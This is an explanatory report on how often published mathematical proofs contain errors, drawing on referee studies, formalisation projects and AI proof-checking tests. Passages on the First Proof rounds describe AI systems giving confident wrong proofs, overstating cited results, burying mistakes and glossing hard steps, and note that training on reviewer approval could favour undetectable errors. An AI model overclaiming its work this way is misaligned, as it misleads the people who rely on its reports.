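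The person running a checker can also change the rate. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) run theirs several times on each proof and reject the proof if any run finds an error. Extra runs can only add flags, so they tend to catch more real errors and raise more false alarms. They tested the method on 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. This gave only an upper limit on false alarms, because a flag that matches none of the 109 may point to an undisclosed error.

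In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did measure how often their checker was right. They ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a leading journal, TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Many were trivial, such as a wrong cross-reference. But 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had a "potentially substantive" mistake, one that might change a result or mislead a reader.

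The team then checked all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake in each of these papers, so that rate may not hold for the others. To find out how many mistakes the checker missed, the team planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. The checker and the human reviewers agreed less on severity. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 substantive and the reviewers 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

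These rates cover whole machine-learning papers, including their experiments, so they are not failure rates for proofs. Only 54% of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, but some of those were fatal. One ICLR paper claimed to prove that a certain neural network always gives different graphs different summaries, provided that each of its component functions always gives different inputs different outputs. A human reviewer found a counterexample using two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. If the network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, both graphs get the summary {0, 1, 2, 3}, because the summary pools the numbers from before and after the swap. The proof had assumed that graphs with equal pools must also match node by node. In another paper, on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the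 four main theoretical results.

The error rate was even higher in a tiny sample of AI-written mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI checker that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

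### The estimates side by side

| Source | Sample | What counts | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 papers reviewed by Bergman | Serious error | 33% (false result: 13%) | One reader, one area, not random |
| Grcar, as reported by Bernstein | Mathematics papers, by field | Published correction | Well below 1% in almost every field | Misses errors that nobody finds or corrects |
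| Nautilus | About 60 papers by Voevodsky | Known error | About 3% | One author; misses undiscovered errors |
| Rao and colleagues | About 2.6 million arXiv papers, all subjects | Withdrawal for a critical error | About 0.2% | Someone has to notice the error and withdraw the paper |
| Oppenlaender | Ten publishers, all fields | Retraction for any reason | 0.04% to 3.2% | Includes misconduct; varies with publishers' policies |
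| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv mathematics papers | Error verdict from an AI system | 3.6% to 13.6%, by field | No false-alarm rate; inconsistent figures |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 machine-learning papers | Potentially substantive mistake flagged by AI | 24% to 36%, by venue | Not only proofs; severity is disputed |
| *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* | 11 OpenAI preprints | Nontrivial mistake confirmed by experts | 100% | Tiny sample; unrefereed preprints |

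Lamport's count is the most relevant to published proofs, because a human expert read each paper closely and Lamport set aside the easy mistakes. It shows that serious errors can be common in a respectable field, but not that a third of all mathematics papers have them. The correction and withdrawal rates are best read as minimums. Error rates also depend heavily on how serious a mistake must be to count. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 7 of the 50 theorems (14%) are false as printed, but mostly because of slips.

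### Bernstein's proposal for measuring the rate

Bernstein, a cryptographer, concludes that the existing evidence is too weak to rule out an error rate below 1% or one above 50%. People who believe that errors are common rely on anecdotes, Lamport's non-random sample, or the fact that some authors bother to have a computer check their proofs, while those who believe that errors are rare tend simply to assert it. One cryptography textbook calls security proofs an "iron-clad guarantee", yet its authors had to correct one of their theorems because it lacked a condition that the proof needed. Most authors don't have a computer check their proofs, which might mean that they trust them or that they find the software too hard to use.

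He proposes to settle the question for one pool of papers at a time:

1. Define the pool and draw about 100 papers from it at random.
2. For each paper, publish either a computer-checked version of its proofs or a counterexample to one of its steps.
3. Count a paper as wrong as soon as one of its claims turns out to be false.
4. Ask the authors about any gap that neither method resolves.

Bernstein argues that another careful reading would not be enough, because the reader might repeat the author's mistake. He can tolerate leaving about ten papers in a hundred unresolved, unless the true error rate is close to zero. A random sample with as many errors as Bergman found would rule out the lowest estimates. If at most 1% of papers were wrong, the chance of finding 28 or more wrong ones in a random sample of 84 would be about 1 in 10³⁴.

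For his first pool, Bernstein chose 2024 preprints about algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems. He fixed the random sequence in advance so that anyone can reproduce it, and excluded papers by his recent co-authors. He expected to need less than a day for a paper with a counterexample and eventually less than a week for one with a correct proof. He writes in *Proofs* that he has started. He considers the first paper drawn an example of an analysis that is labeled a proof but relies on unproven assumptions.

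The plan would reliably measure how often papers contain errors, but it deliberately ignores severity. A missing condition that takes one line to add counts the same as a false theorem. Bernstein defends this by arguing that severity is subjective and that people rely on theorems as printed. To learn how often gaps are fatal, someone would have to go back through the counterexamples and grade the severity of each error.

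### Are the claims usually true anyway?

Gwern's impression that most flawed proofs have true conclusions rests on anecdotes, including one from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In Rota's account, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers before they could be printed. She fixed every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that nobody could fix.

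Bergman's reviews support a weaker version of this. Of the 28 papers with serious errors, he reported no false results in 17 and at least one in the other 11. That split was nine to eight in the first 51 reviews and eight to three in the remaining 33. Gwern's impression is therefore fair for the whole set, but false results were not unusual.

The 17 may also include false claims that nobody has refuted. A reviewer who finds a bad step can't always tell whether the theorem is true, and authors who retract often can't either. Bernstein lists a theorem that Daniel Biss and Benson Farb withdrew from a leading journal in 2009, commenting that it "should be considered an open problem". But Lamport left out easily corrected mistakes. Those probably occur mostly in papers whose claims are true, so including them would make Gwern's pattern look stronger.

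As with Baker's argument, the answer depends on which claim one asks about. According to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, engineers at the AI company found counterexamples in 2026 to an assertion used in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result about the building blocks of finite groups. The assertion is false, but the theorem is true and has other proofs.

In talks over about ten years, Lamport said there was evidence that a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. In Bergman's reviews, 13% of papers had a result known to be false.

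## When every step is checked by computer, how many gaps turn out to be fatal?

Formalisation gives the best available evidence on how often a gap is fatal, because someone who formalises a proof has to fill every gap. A careful reader such as Bergman looks hardest at the steps that seem doubtful, and collections of famous failures leave out the harmless gaps. The formaliser works through a known body of argument from end to end and meets the harmless gaps as well as the fatal ones.

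Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a written proof may be wrong even when Lean accepts an AI system's translation of it, because the system may have changed the argument. The most useful projects for counting fatal gaps follow the printed proof and record where it failed.

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* contains statements without their proofs. Over ten months, its compilers translated the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand, out of the 207 that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. They reviewed each translation and then had AI models audit it. The audit found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers, and mistakes in the compilers' translation for 11. The other 7 papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial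 one, and the printed theorem is false without it.

One of the seven is a 2021 theorem about random sets by Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park. Take a list of items and include each one in a set with probability p. For a property that a set can't lose by gaining items, the threshold is the value of p at which the random set has the property half the time. The theorem gives an upper limit for it:

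threshold ≤ K · q · log ℓ

Here K is a constant, and q is another number that depends on the property. The parameter ℓ is the size of the largest set that has the property but would lose it if any item were removed.

If the property is "contains item 1", the only set on that list is the one containing just item 1, so ℓ = 1 and log ℓ = 0. But the random set contains item 1 with probability p, so the threshold is ½, and the theorem implies that ½ ≤ 0. The theorem needed the added condition ℓ ≥ 2.

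The compilers list ten such slips in nine papers. They found two in their own review, and the AI audits found the other eight. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao omits a necessary assumption that a certain set is non-empty. Alexander Smith defined a constant as the "least" number with a property when he meant the greatest. In a paper by Park and Huy Tuan Pham, the missing assumption also matters inside the proof. The proof's last step derives a contradiction from E ≥ cE, where E is an average and c is greater than 1. This is a contradiction only if E is positive and finite, because if E = 0 the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true.

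None of this tests the proofs in the 50 papers. By 2 October 2026, users of a public benchmark had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so those 40 statements are true. But the benchmark accepts any valid proof, whether or not it follows the published one, so a published proof could still contain a fatal gap. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean. The people who compiled it rated all 207 papers for ease of statement on a five-point scale, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest level and none from the two hardest.

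### The low individual-degree test

Lu and colleagues did test a published proof step by step. They formalised the roughly hundred-page proof of the theorem that replaced Vidick's faulty low-degree test. AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. When an agent or reviewer suspected that the paper and the formal version disagreed, the project's rules required a "gap note" setting out the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed correction. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper, repair the Lean code or close the note.

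The project produced 25 gap notes. Lu and colleagues sort them by what the team did: it found no discrepancy in 9 cases, repaired the formalisation in 13 and corrected a theorem statement in 3. A reader might conclude that the paper had only three errors, but some of the 13 repairs dealt with bounds that were wrong in print. Sorting the notes by where the fault lay gives a different split. Thirteen concern the paper's text, and 12 concern only the formalisation or were false alarms. Two of the 13 are about the same step, which leaves 12 separate faults in the paper:

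| Fault in the paper | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Side condition too weak | 2 | Slip |
| Misprint or misleading wording | 2 | Slip |
| Wrong error bound | 5 | Repairable |
| Boundary case left out | 3 | Repairable |

Both weak side conditions concern k, a number that controls how many samples the proof takes. The paper requires k ≥ md, where m is the number of variables and d the degree, but a later stage needs k ≥ 400md. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a typo. The printed condition also allows k = 0 when d = 0. The theorem's error bound contains the factor k², so in that case the bound is zero, which implies that the provers' answers match a polynomial perfectly even if they sometimes fail the test. The printed theorem is false in this case for much the same reason as the one with log ℓ.

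Some of the wrong bounds missed by very little. The proof works up from m variables to m + 1, and at one point it relies on the inequality

(1 + 1/(100m))(m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

This holds for every m ≥ 2 but fails at m = 1, where the left side is 4.04 and the right side is 4. A sharper estimate of the error reduces the left side to about 2.42, which closes the gap.

Another bound was wrong by a factor of k. The proof adds up k errors, each roughly proportional to k, so the total should have been 46k²m (leaving out a common factor), but the paper gave 46km. The next step adds a second error of at most 46k²m and needs the sum to be no more than 100k²m. The corrected sum is at most 92k²m, which still fits. If the proof had allowed only 90k²m, the later bounds would have had to change as well.

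None of the 12 faults was fatal. Correcting the two side conditions did not change the theorem's conclusion, and Lu and colleagues later proved a stronger error bound. Vidick has since used their library to complete a formal proof of MIP* = RE. The project's outline of the argument contains 181 definitions and statements, so the paper had about one fault for every 15.

This is only one proof, and perhaps a better one than most. Ji and colleagues wrote it after discovering that an earlier version of the theorem had failed, so they had good reason to be careful.

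### Kepler, Morse and Roby

Most other formalisation projects have left less detailed records. The largest of the older ones concerned the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual ways of stacking them in layers. Thomas Hales had proved it with heavy use of computation, and he began a formal proof after ordinary review ran into difficulties. The theorem survived all the corrections that followed. *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* (Avigad, 2023) reports one major correction and quotes Hales's team as saying that the project also corrected hundreds of small errors. The team called such corrections a routine part of any formalisation.

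Sébastien Gouëzel found a more serious error when he tried to formalise Vladimir Shchur's version of the Morse lemma. The lemma says that in certain curved spaces, a path that is nearly as short as possible stays close to the shortest one, and Shchur had worked out the best possible bound on the distance between them. Avigad describes the repair as nontrivial. The gap was fatal to Shchur's proof unless the repair kept his method.

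In 2024 a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem exposed a lemma that was probably false. Bernstein identifies it as Lemma 8 in a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby and quotes the verdict that it "seems to be false". He adds that a 1978 book appendix on the same topic also had errors. Wheeler (2024), in *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error*, relays a news summary saying that Antoine Chambert-Loir came across the error while translating older proofs and that mathematicians quickly fixed it. The lemma was part of the foundations of a widely used branch of mathematics. If the verdict is right, the gap was fatal to Roby's lemma but not to the theory built on it.

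Formalisation may also have exposed a gap that was fatal to a paper's main theorem. The Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath formalised a widely cited 2006 paper on a model of the Higgs particle and found that its central theorem, about stability, is false. Physicists have formalised far less of their literature than mathematicians have of theirs, so more such cases may emerge.

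### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a theorem that lists them all. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

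In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Teams of AI agents under human direction wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original, so the project tested much of the printed argument as well as the final theorem.

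Bernstein records that Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on the classification. If all of these claims come from the original proof, that is about one false claim for every 500 pages. Some may be slips, since leaving out a trivial condition is enough to make a claim false.

At least one error, a false assertion in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was fatal to that proof. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls the result a key theorem in the classification. Mathematicians at Axiom Math replaced the proof with a different argument, developed from Ronald Solomon's 1976 work, and used Lean to check the version of the theorem for simple groups. The classification itself was unaffected, and it is better protected than a typical paper because some of its parts have more than one proof.

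### Nine papers about programming languages

The theorems in ordinary papers have usually had less scrutiny than the classification. Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012), in *Run Your Research*, examined nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming. They rewrote each paper's definitions as a runnable program, turned its claims into testable properties, and tried examples, many of them randomly generated, instead of writing full formal proofs. Such testing can refute a claim but can't prove one, so their count of mistakes is a minimum.

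They found mistakes in all nine papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them. In five papers, a theorem was false as stated. Klein and colleagues could fix three of these. For the other two, they could not find and verify a fix in a modest amount of time. Their descriptions support the following grades, based on the worst mistake in each paper:

| Authors of the paper | Worst mistake | Grade |
|---|---|---|
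| Sculthorpe and Nilsson | A rule names the wrong kind of expression, after an error in copying from a machine-checked version | Slip |
| Liu and others | A procedure for putting programs into a standard form gets stuck on some of them | Repairable |
| Ziarek and others | A theorem about reusing stored results fails if a stored result is wrong | Fatal to the printed claim |
| Chaudhuri | A thread that should wait runs forever instead, though no test refuted the theorem | No gap found in the proof |
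| McCarthy | A lemma that the translation of programs relies on is false | Fatal to the printed claim |
| Midtgaard and Jensen | Two methods of analysis that the paper calls equivalent give different answers | Repairable |
| Rompf and others | A translation omits steps and applies a shortcut where it is unsound | Repairable |
| Swamy and others | Two mistakes in a worked example | Slip |
| Schrijvers and others | An algorithm restricts the wrong variables and lacks a rule | Repairable |

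The grade for the paper by Ziarek and others is open to dispute. A program can save time by looking up earlier results in a table instead of computing them again, and the paper's theorem is that this never changes what the program does. Random tests quickly refuted the theorem, because it also covers tables with wrong entries. It is probably true for a program that starts with an empty table, which is the case that matters, but the paper doesn't prove it. The proof goes one step at a time and the table fills up along the way, so the proof needs a more general claim about tables whose entries are correct, which the paper never states.

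McCarthy's paper had the most mistakes, eight, despite a pencil-and-paper proof that its method was correct. McCarthy also co-wrote the study that found them. Repairing the translation seemed to require giving up a property that another part of the translation relied on.

Swamy and others gave machine-checked proofs of all their results except those about one feature, and the faulty example is in the section explaining that feature. Sculthorpe and Nilsson's original was machine-checked, and they made the error when copying it out for readers.

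Klein and colleagues judged that no flaw invalidated the essential contribution of any of the nine papers. But two of the nine had a theorem that was false as printed and that the team could not quickly fix, a much worse record than that of the long mathematical proofs above. The sample is small, and it is not random, because the team chose papers that suited their software.

### Which theorems people choose to formalise

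Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of theorems. Before AI did most of the work, formalising a major theorem took a team of specialists years, and few people would spend that long on a result they expected to fail. They chose famous theorems that other mathematicians had used for decades, and a fatal error would probably have come to light already. A false theorem also has no formal proof (unless the proof assistant has a bug), so a list of completed projects leaves out any formalisation that people abandoned because the theorem was false, even if they corrected the paper or told its author.

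Some mathematicians have chosen a theorem for formal checking because they doubted the proof. Hales did so after his trouble with referees. Peter Scholze asked for a check of a theorem from his own lecture notes, and according to Avigad, volunteers had verified all of the part he was unsure about six months later. Avigad also describes a proof that had no long record of use, Thomas Bloom's solution of a problem about sums of fractions, which Bloom and Bhavik Mehta formalised in 2022 while the paper was still with a journal. All three theorems held up, which is mildly reassuring, but these are few cases, and all of them involve first-rate mathematicians.

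AI has made formalisation easier, so people can now apply it to work that nobody has had time to check carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, reports that three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, so an estimate of the failure rate based only on papers with code would have missed them all.

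The table below summarizes the projects. "Repaired" includes slips, and a false lemma counts as fatal to a claim even if the theorem that relied on it still held.

| Project | Gaps found | Repaired | Fatal to a proof | Fatal to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 *Annals* statements | 10 slips in 9 papers | 10 | Not tested | None known; 40 corrected statements have formal proofs |
| Low individual-degree test | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
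| Kepler conjecture | Hundreds of small errors, 1 major | All | None reported | 0 |
| Shchur's bound for the Morse lemma | 1 | 1 | 1 if the repair needed a new method, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Roby's Lemma 8 | 1 | 0, but the wider theory was sound after a fix | 1 | Probably 1 (the lemma) |
| 2006 Higgs paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (the main theorem) |
| Classification of finite simple groups | More than 30 false claims | Not counted | At least 1 | Up to all of them, depending on how many are slips; the classification stands |
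| Nine programming-language papers | Mistakes in all 9 | Worst mistake mendable in 6 papers | 2 papers | 2 papers, as printed |

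## Why do reviewers accept steps that are wrong?

Most human referees, unlike a proof assistant, do not try to check every step of a proof. They spend a day or two on a paper, work through the steps they distrust, and accept the rest without checking. They find many errors this way, but they have a good chance of missing a false step that looks ordinary.

### What referees check

Mathematicians told Greiffenhagen that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, though one had spent about six weeks on one. Most journals ask for only one report, because a second referee would have to repeat all the work. Referees also disagree about what their job is. In a survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check every detail. Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found that some check everything while others trust certain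 authors.

Most referees look for the turning points of an argument and study those instead of reading from the first line to the last. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees opens a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, knowing from experience that the difficulty has to be there. Another, refereeing a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". A third said that older mathematicians who can see how to prove a lemma don't read the proof in the paper. Such a referee has checked that some proof exists, perhaps of a slightly different lemma, but not that the author's proof is correct.

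This is a reasonable way to use scarce time, because an expert who knows where earlier attempts failed will find a mistake there much faster than someone who reads line by line. The weakness is that authors and referees tend to skip the same steps. If each overlooks one false step in ten, and their oversights are independent, one false step in a hundred will get past both. But if they overlook the same steps, because those steps look obvious to any expert, one in ten will get past both, and the referee will catch nothing the author missed.

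The author's name also affects how closely referees read. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they check newcomers more carefully and trust established authors mainly within their own specialities. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante gave nine mathematicians six arguments and varied whether a colleague or an undergraduate had supposedly written them. Verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author, and most of the mathematicians accepted arguments they attributed to a colleague.

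Some papers get even less attention. Frans and Kosolosky quote the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thinks most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because the referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. This is only his impression, but editors told Greiffenhagen they sometimes publish a paper based on a sketchy report because they have already kept the author waiting too long.

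### Disagreement about a short proof

Even mathematicians who read every line may disagree. In 2013 Matthew Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Lara Alcock published *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, for which they asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short calculus argument. It starts from the usual rule for integrating a power of x, which works for every exponent k except −1. With a suitable choice of constant, the rule gives

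(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, which suggests that the integral of 1/x is ln x. That is true, but inferring it this way assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always so.

About 27% of the mathematicians called the proof valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who had accepted it kept their verdict after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. Missing the gap therefore explains only part of the disagreement, because many people could see it and still think it acceptable.

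Referees of longer papers can be unsure for months. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both believed was wrong, and they could not find the mistake. Referees also object to correct proofs. One wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!"

### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky described both of his known errors in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. He made the first in a paper with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. Topologists study shapes that can be bent and stretched, and describe a shape by recording the paths in it, the ways of deforming one path into another, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a fairly simple kind of algebra could do this for every shape. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample showing that the algebra cannot fully describe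 even the surface of an ordinary ball.

Simpson had not found the faulty step in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, so readers could not tell whether the mistake was in their paper or in his counterexample. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. The theorem was false, but Voevodsky went on believing it until the autumn of 2013. By his account, other mathematicians avoided using the result, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov, who both had strong reputations by then.

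Voevodsky's second error was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundations of his later work. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

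Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they know to be correct. Kempe's double swap looked like such arguments.

A long list of citations does not show that anyone has checked a proof either. Duchin notes in *Failure Modes for Proofs* that Daniel Biss's work had gathered 30 citations before word of a fatal error spread. She adds that mathematicians do not expect to check a proof before using its result.

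### Local and global errors

Terence Tao distinguishes local errors from global ones. A local error, usually a slip or a repairable gap, affects one step, and the author can often patch it without changing the rest of the proof. A global error means that the whole method cannot work, even if individual steps are patched.

Bruce Kleiner and John Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, but these errors were local, and Perelman's own methods could correct them. Vinay Deolalikar's 2010 attempt to prove that P ≠ NP had a global error. He argued that certain logic puzzles are hard because their solutions fall into widely separated clusters. Critics replied that the solutions to another family of puzzles cluster in the same way, yet a computer can solve those puzzles quickly by a method taught in school algebra. If Deolalikar's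 argument worked, it would also show that these easy puzzles are hard.

The critics could tell that the method failed without finding the first false line. Referees use the same kind of test when they ask whether a result seems too strong, or whether an author's techniques could prove it. This may be the more productive way to look for errors, since Duchin observes that counterexamples and awkward consequences discredit theorems more often than finding the mistake in the proof does. In the early 1990s, for example, Gaoyong Zhang published a theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* about whether a solid with larger slices must have a larger volume. It relied on the claim that the four-dimensional cube lacks a certain property. In 1997 Alexander Koldobsky showed that the cube has the property, and Zhang then published the opposite theorem in the same journal.

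It can take years to learn whether an error in a proof can be repaired. In February 2007 Julius Shaneson and Sylvain Cappell posted a solution to a famous problem about counting the grid points inside a circle. Referees and others found an error within weeks, and the two men posted corrected versions in March and July. They withdrew the paper in 2014, saying they had not managed to produce a version without errors. Each error may have looked local when someone found it.

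### AI-written proofs in First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions the mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) describes the first round, which had ten problems and ran from 5 to 13 February 2026. The round was meant to measure what AI could prove, but it also showed how hard the proofs were to judge. According to Scientific American, the organisers' own tests of AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct.

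OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that the company at first thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct. Within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, OpenAI concluded that the proof was wrong. It still thought five of its other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

Google DeepMind had more trouble judging a proof that nobody refuted. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that all three specialists consulted before the deadline judged its proof for Problem 8 correct. A mathematician at the company had doubts despite the unanimous verdict, so the team asked more people. In the end, five of seven experts accepted the proof and two called it incomplete. None of the seven claimed to have found an error. Most thought some steps were vague, and they disagreed about whether a journal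 would accept that.

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that the first round showed how difficult such proofs are to check. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the AI systems overstated results from the literature and buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Abouzaid added that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make some of these mistakes. Referees can miss such mistakes because they skip easy steps, assuming that an author who can handle the hard steps will get the easy ones right. Training may make the problem worse if it rewards proofs that pass review, because it then favours errors that reviewers miss.

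In the second round, in June 2026, 30 experts formally refereed 39 proofs from four AI systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees reviewed each proof without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen proofs passed, 12 of them with minor revisions. The other 22 failed, three of them because they needed major revisions.

The referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Referees of human papers often accept such a phrase and move on. The referees in this round were experts who had come to Harvard to look for faults, and they caught many of these steps, but a busy referee working alone might have missed them.

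Quick global tests exposed some of the failures. One proof about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another relied on two inequalities that could not both hold after a change of scale, because enlarging the boxes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Another proof relied on a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker form of it would settle an open conjecture.

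Referees found it harder to judge how serious a gap was. The organisers told them to call a gap minor only if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that they would not need to see the correction. This definition is useful, but nobody has reported whether all the gaps judged minor under it can be closed. One proof about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it. They debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions.

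Barkallah and colleagues wanted proofs with undisputed verdicts to test their AI checker. They dropped one system's proofs, then every proof on which the referees disagreed. Of the 16 left, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. The three stronger systems had produced 13 proofs that failed and 16 that passed, which suggests that the referees disagreed mostly about the better proofs.

AI systems have since improved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems in the third round, in October 2026, up from six in June. Referees will therefore see fewer bad proofs from the best systems, and may come to trust those systems as they trust established authors.

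### Where fatal gaps seem to cluster

Five kinds of step recur in accounts of failed proofs. Referees are used to accepting them because all five are also common in sound proofs.

**Reviewers can accept a result cited outside its conditions.** One of DeepMind's two proofs for Problem 7 in the first round failed this way. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a whole number calculated from a shape. If a shape is finite in a suitable sense and has a symmetry that moves every point and undoes itself when repeated, gluing each point to the point it moves to halves the number. An ordinary sphere, for example, has Euler characteristic 2, and gluing opposite points together gives a surface with Euler characteristic 1. For a sphere with infinitely many dimensions, which does not meet the finiteness condition, the number is 1 both before and after gluing. Feng and colleagues call the proof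 critically flawed because it never established that condition. An automatic check had rated the proof fixable and revised it, but the error remained. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) found that an ordinary AI checker accepted two of ten invalid proofs, both of which presented false background facts in a rigorous style.

**An omitted boundary or exceptional case.** Most of the boundary cases that formalisation has exposed, such as n = 2 or log ℓ = 0, were harmless. Wilhelm Grunwald's was not. In 1933 he published a theorem about constructing number systems with prescribed behaviour at chosen primes, and in 1942 George Whaples published a second proof. Both proofs were wrong, because the theorem fails in some cases that involve the prime 2. Shianghao Wang found a counterexample in 1948, which depends on an odd property of the number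 16:

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

For every odd prime p, some whole number x makes one of these factors divisible by p. So 16 looks like an eighth power when tested against any odd prime, but it is not the eighth power of any whole number or fraction. The gap was fatal to the claim as printed, and Wang later proved a corrected version that lists the exceptions.

**A bound assumed to be uniform.** In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is also continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel gave an exception:

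sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

This sum equals x/2 between −π and π and then jumps. At each point, the sum of the terms after the first N is negligible once N is large enough, but the N required grows without limit as x approaches π. Cauchy's proof needs one N that works for all nearby points. Historians still argue about what he meant by convergence, but the theorem as most readers understand it is false.

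A proof in the second round of First Proof contained a related mistake. The problem was to show that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The proof cited a result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. A second equilibrium could consist entirely of the exceptional states, and the proof didn't rule this out. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The error was fatal to the proof, but another AI system proved the claim correctly.

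A referee who checks each lemma separately will miss a mismatch between the conditions of two lemmas. In Kempe's proof, for example, the first of two colour swaps could break the chain that the second needed. The conditions on k in the low individual-degree paper were also mismatched, but harmlessly.

Some proofs replace the argument for a step with a phrase such as "the other case is similar," and the step can be false. Wantzel introduced a false step with "one easily sees." In the second round of First Proof, one system spent pages on the easy parts of the matroid problem, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The referees judged those arguments insufficient.

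The evidence that fatal gaps cluster in these places is mostly anecdotal. The examples above were chosen because they fit, and nobody has counted how often such steps fail compared with other steps in the same proofs. The evidence is somewhat better for citations. In at least eight of the 22 proofs that failed in the second round of First Proof, the referees reported that a crucial step relied on a source that did not support it. But AI systems, which sometimes invent results, wrote all of those proofs, so the share may be much lower among failed proofs by humans.

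## What happened when flawed arguments were relied on for security or safety?

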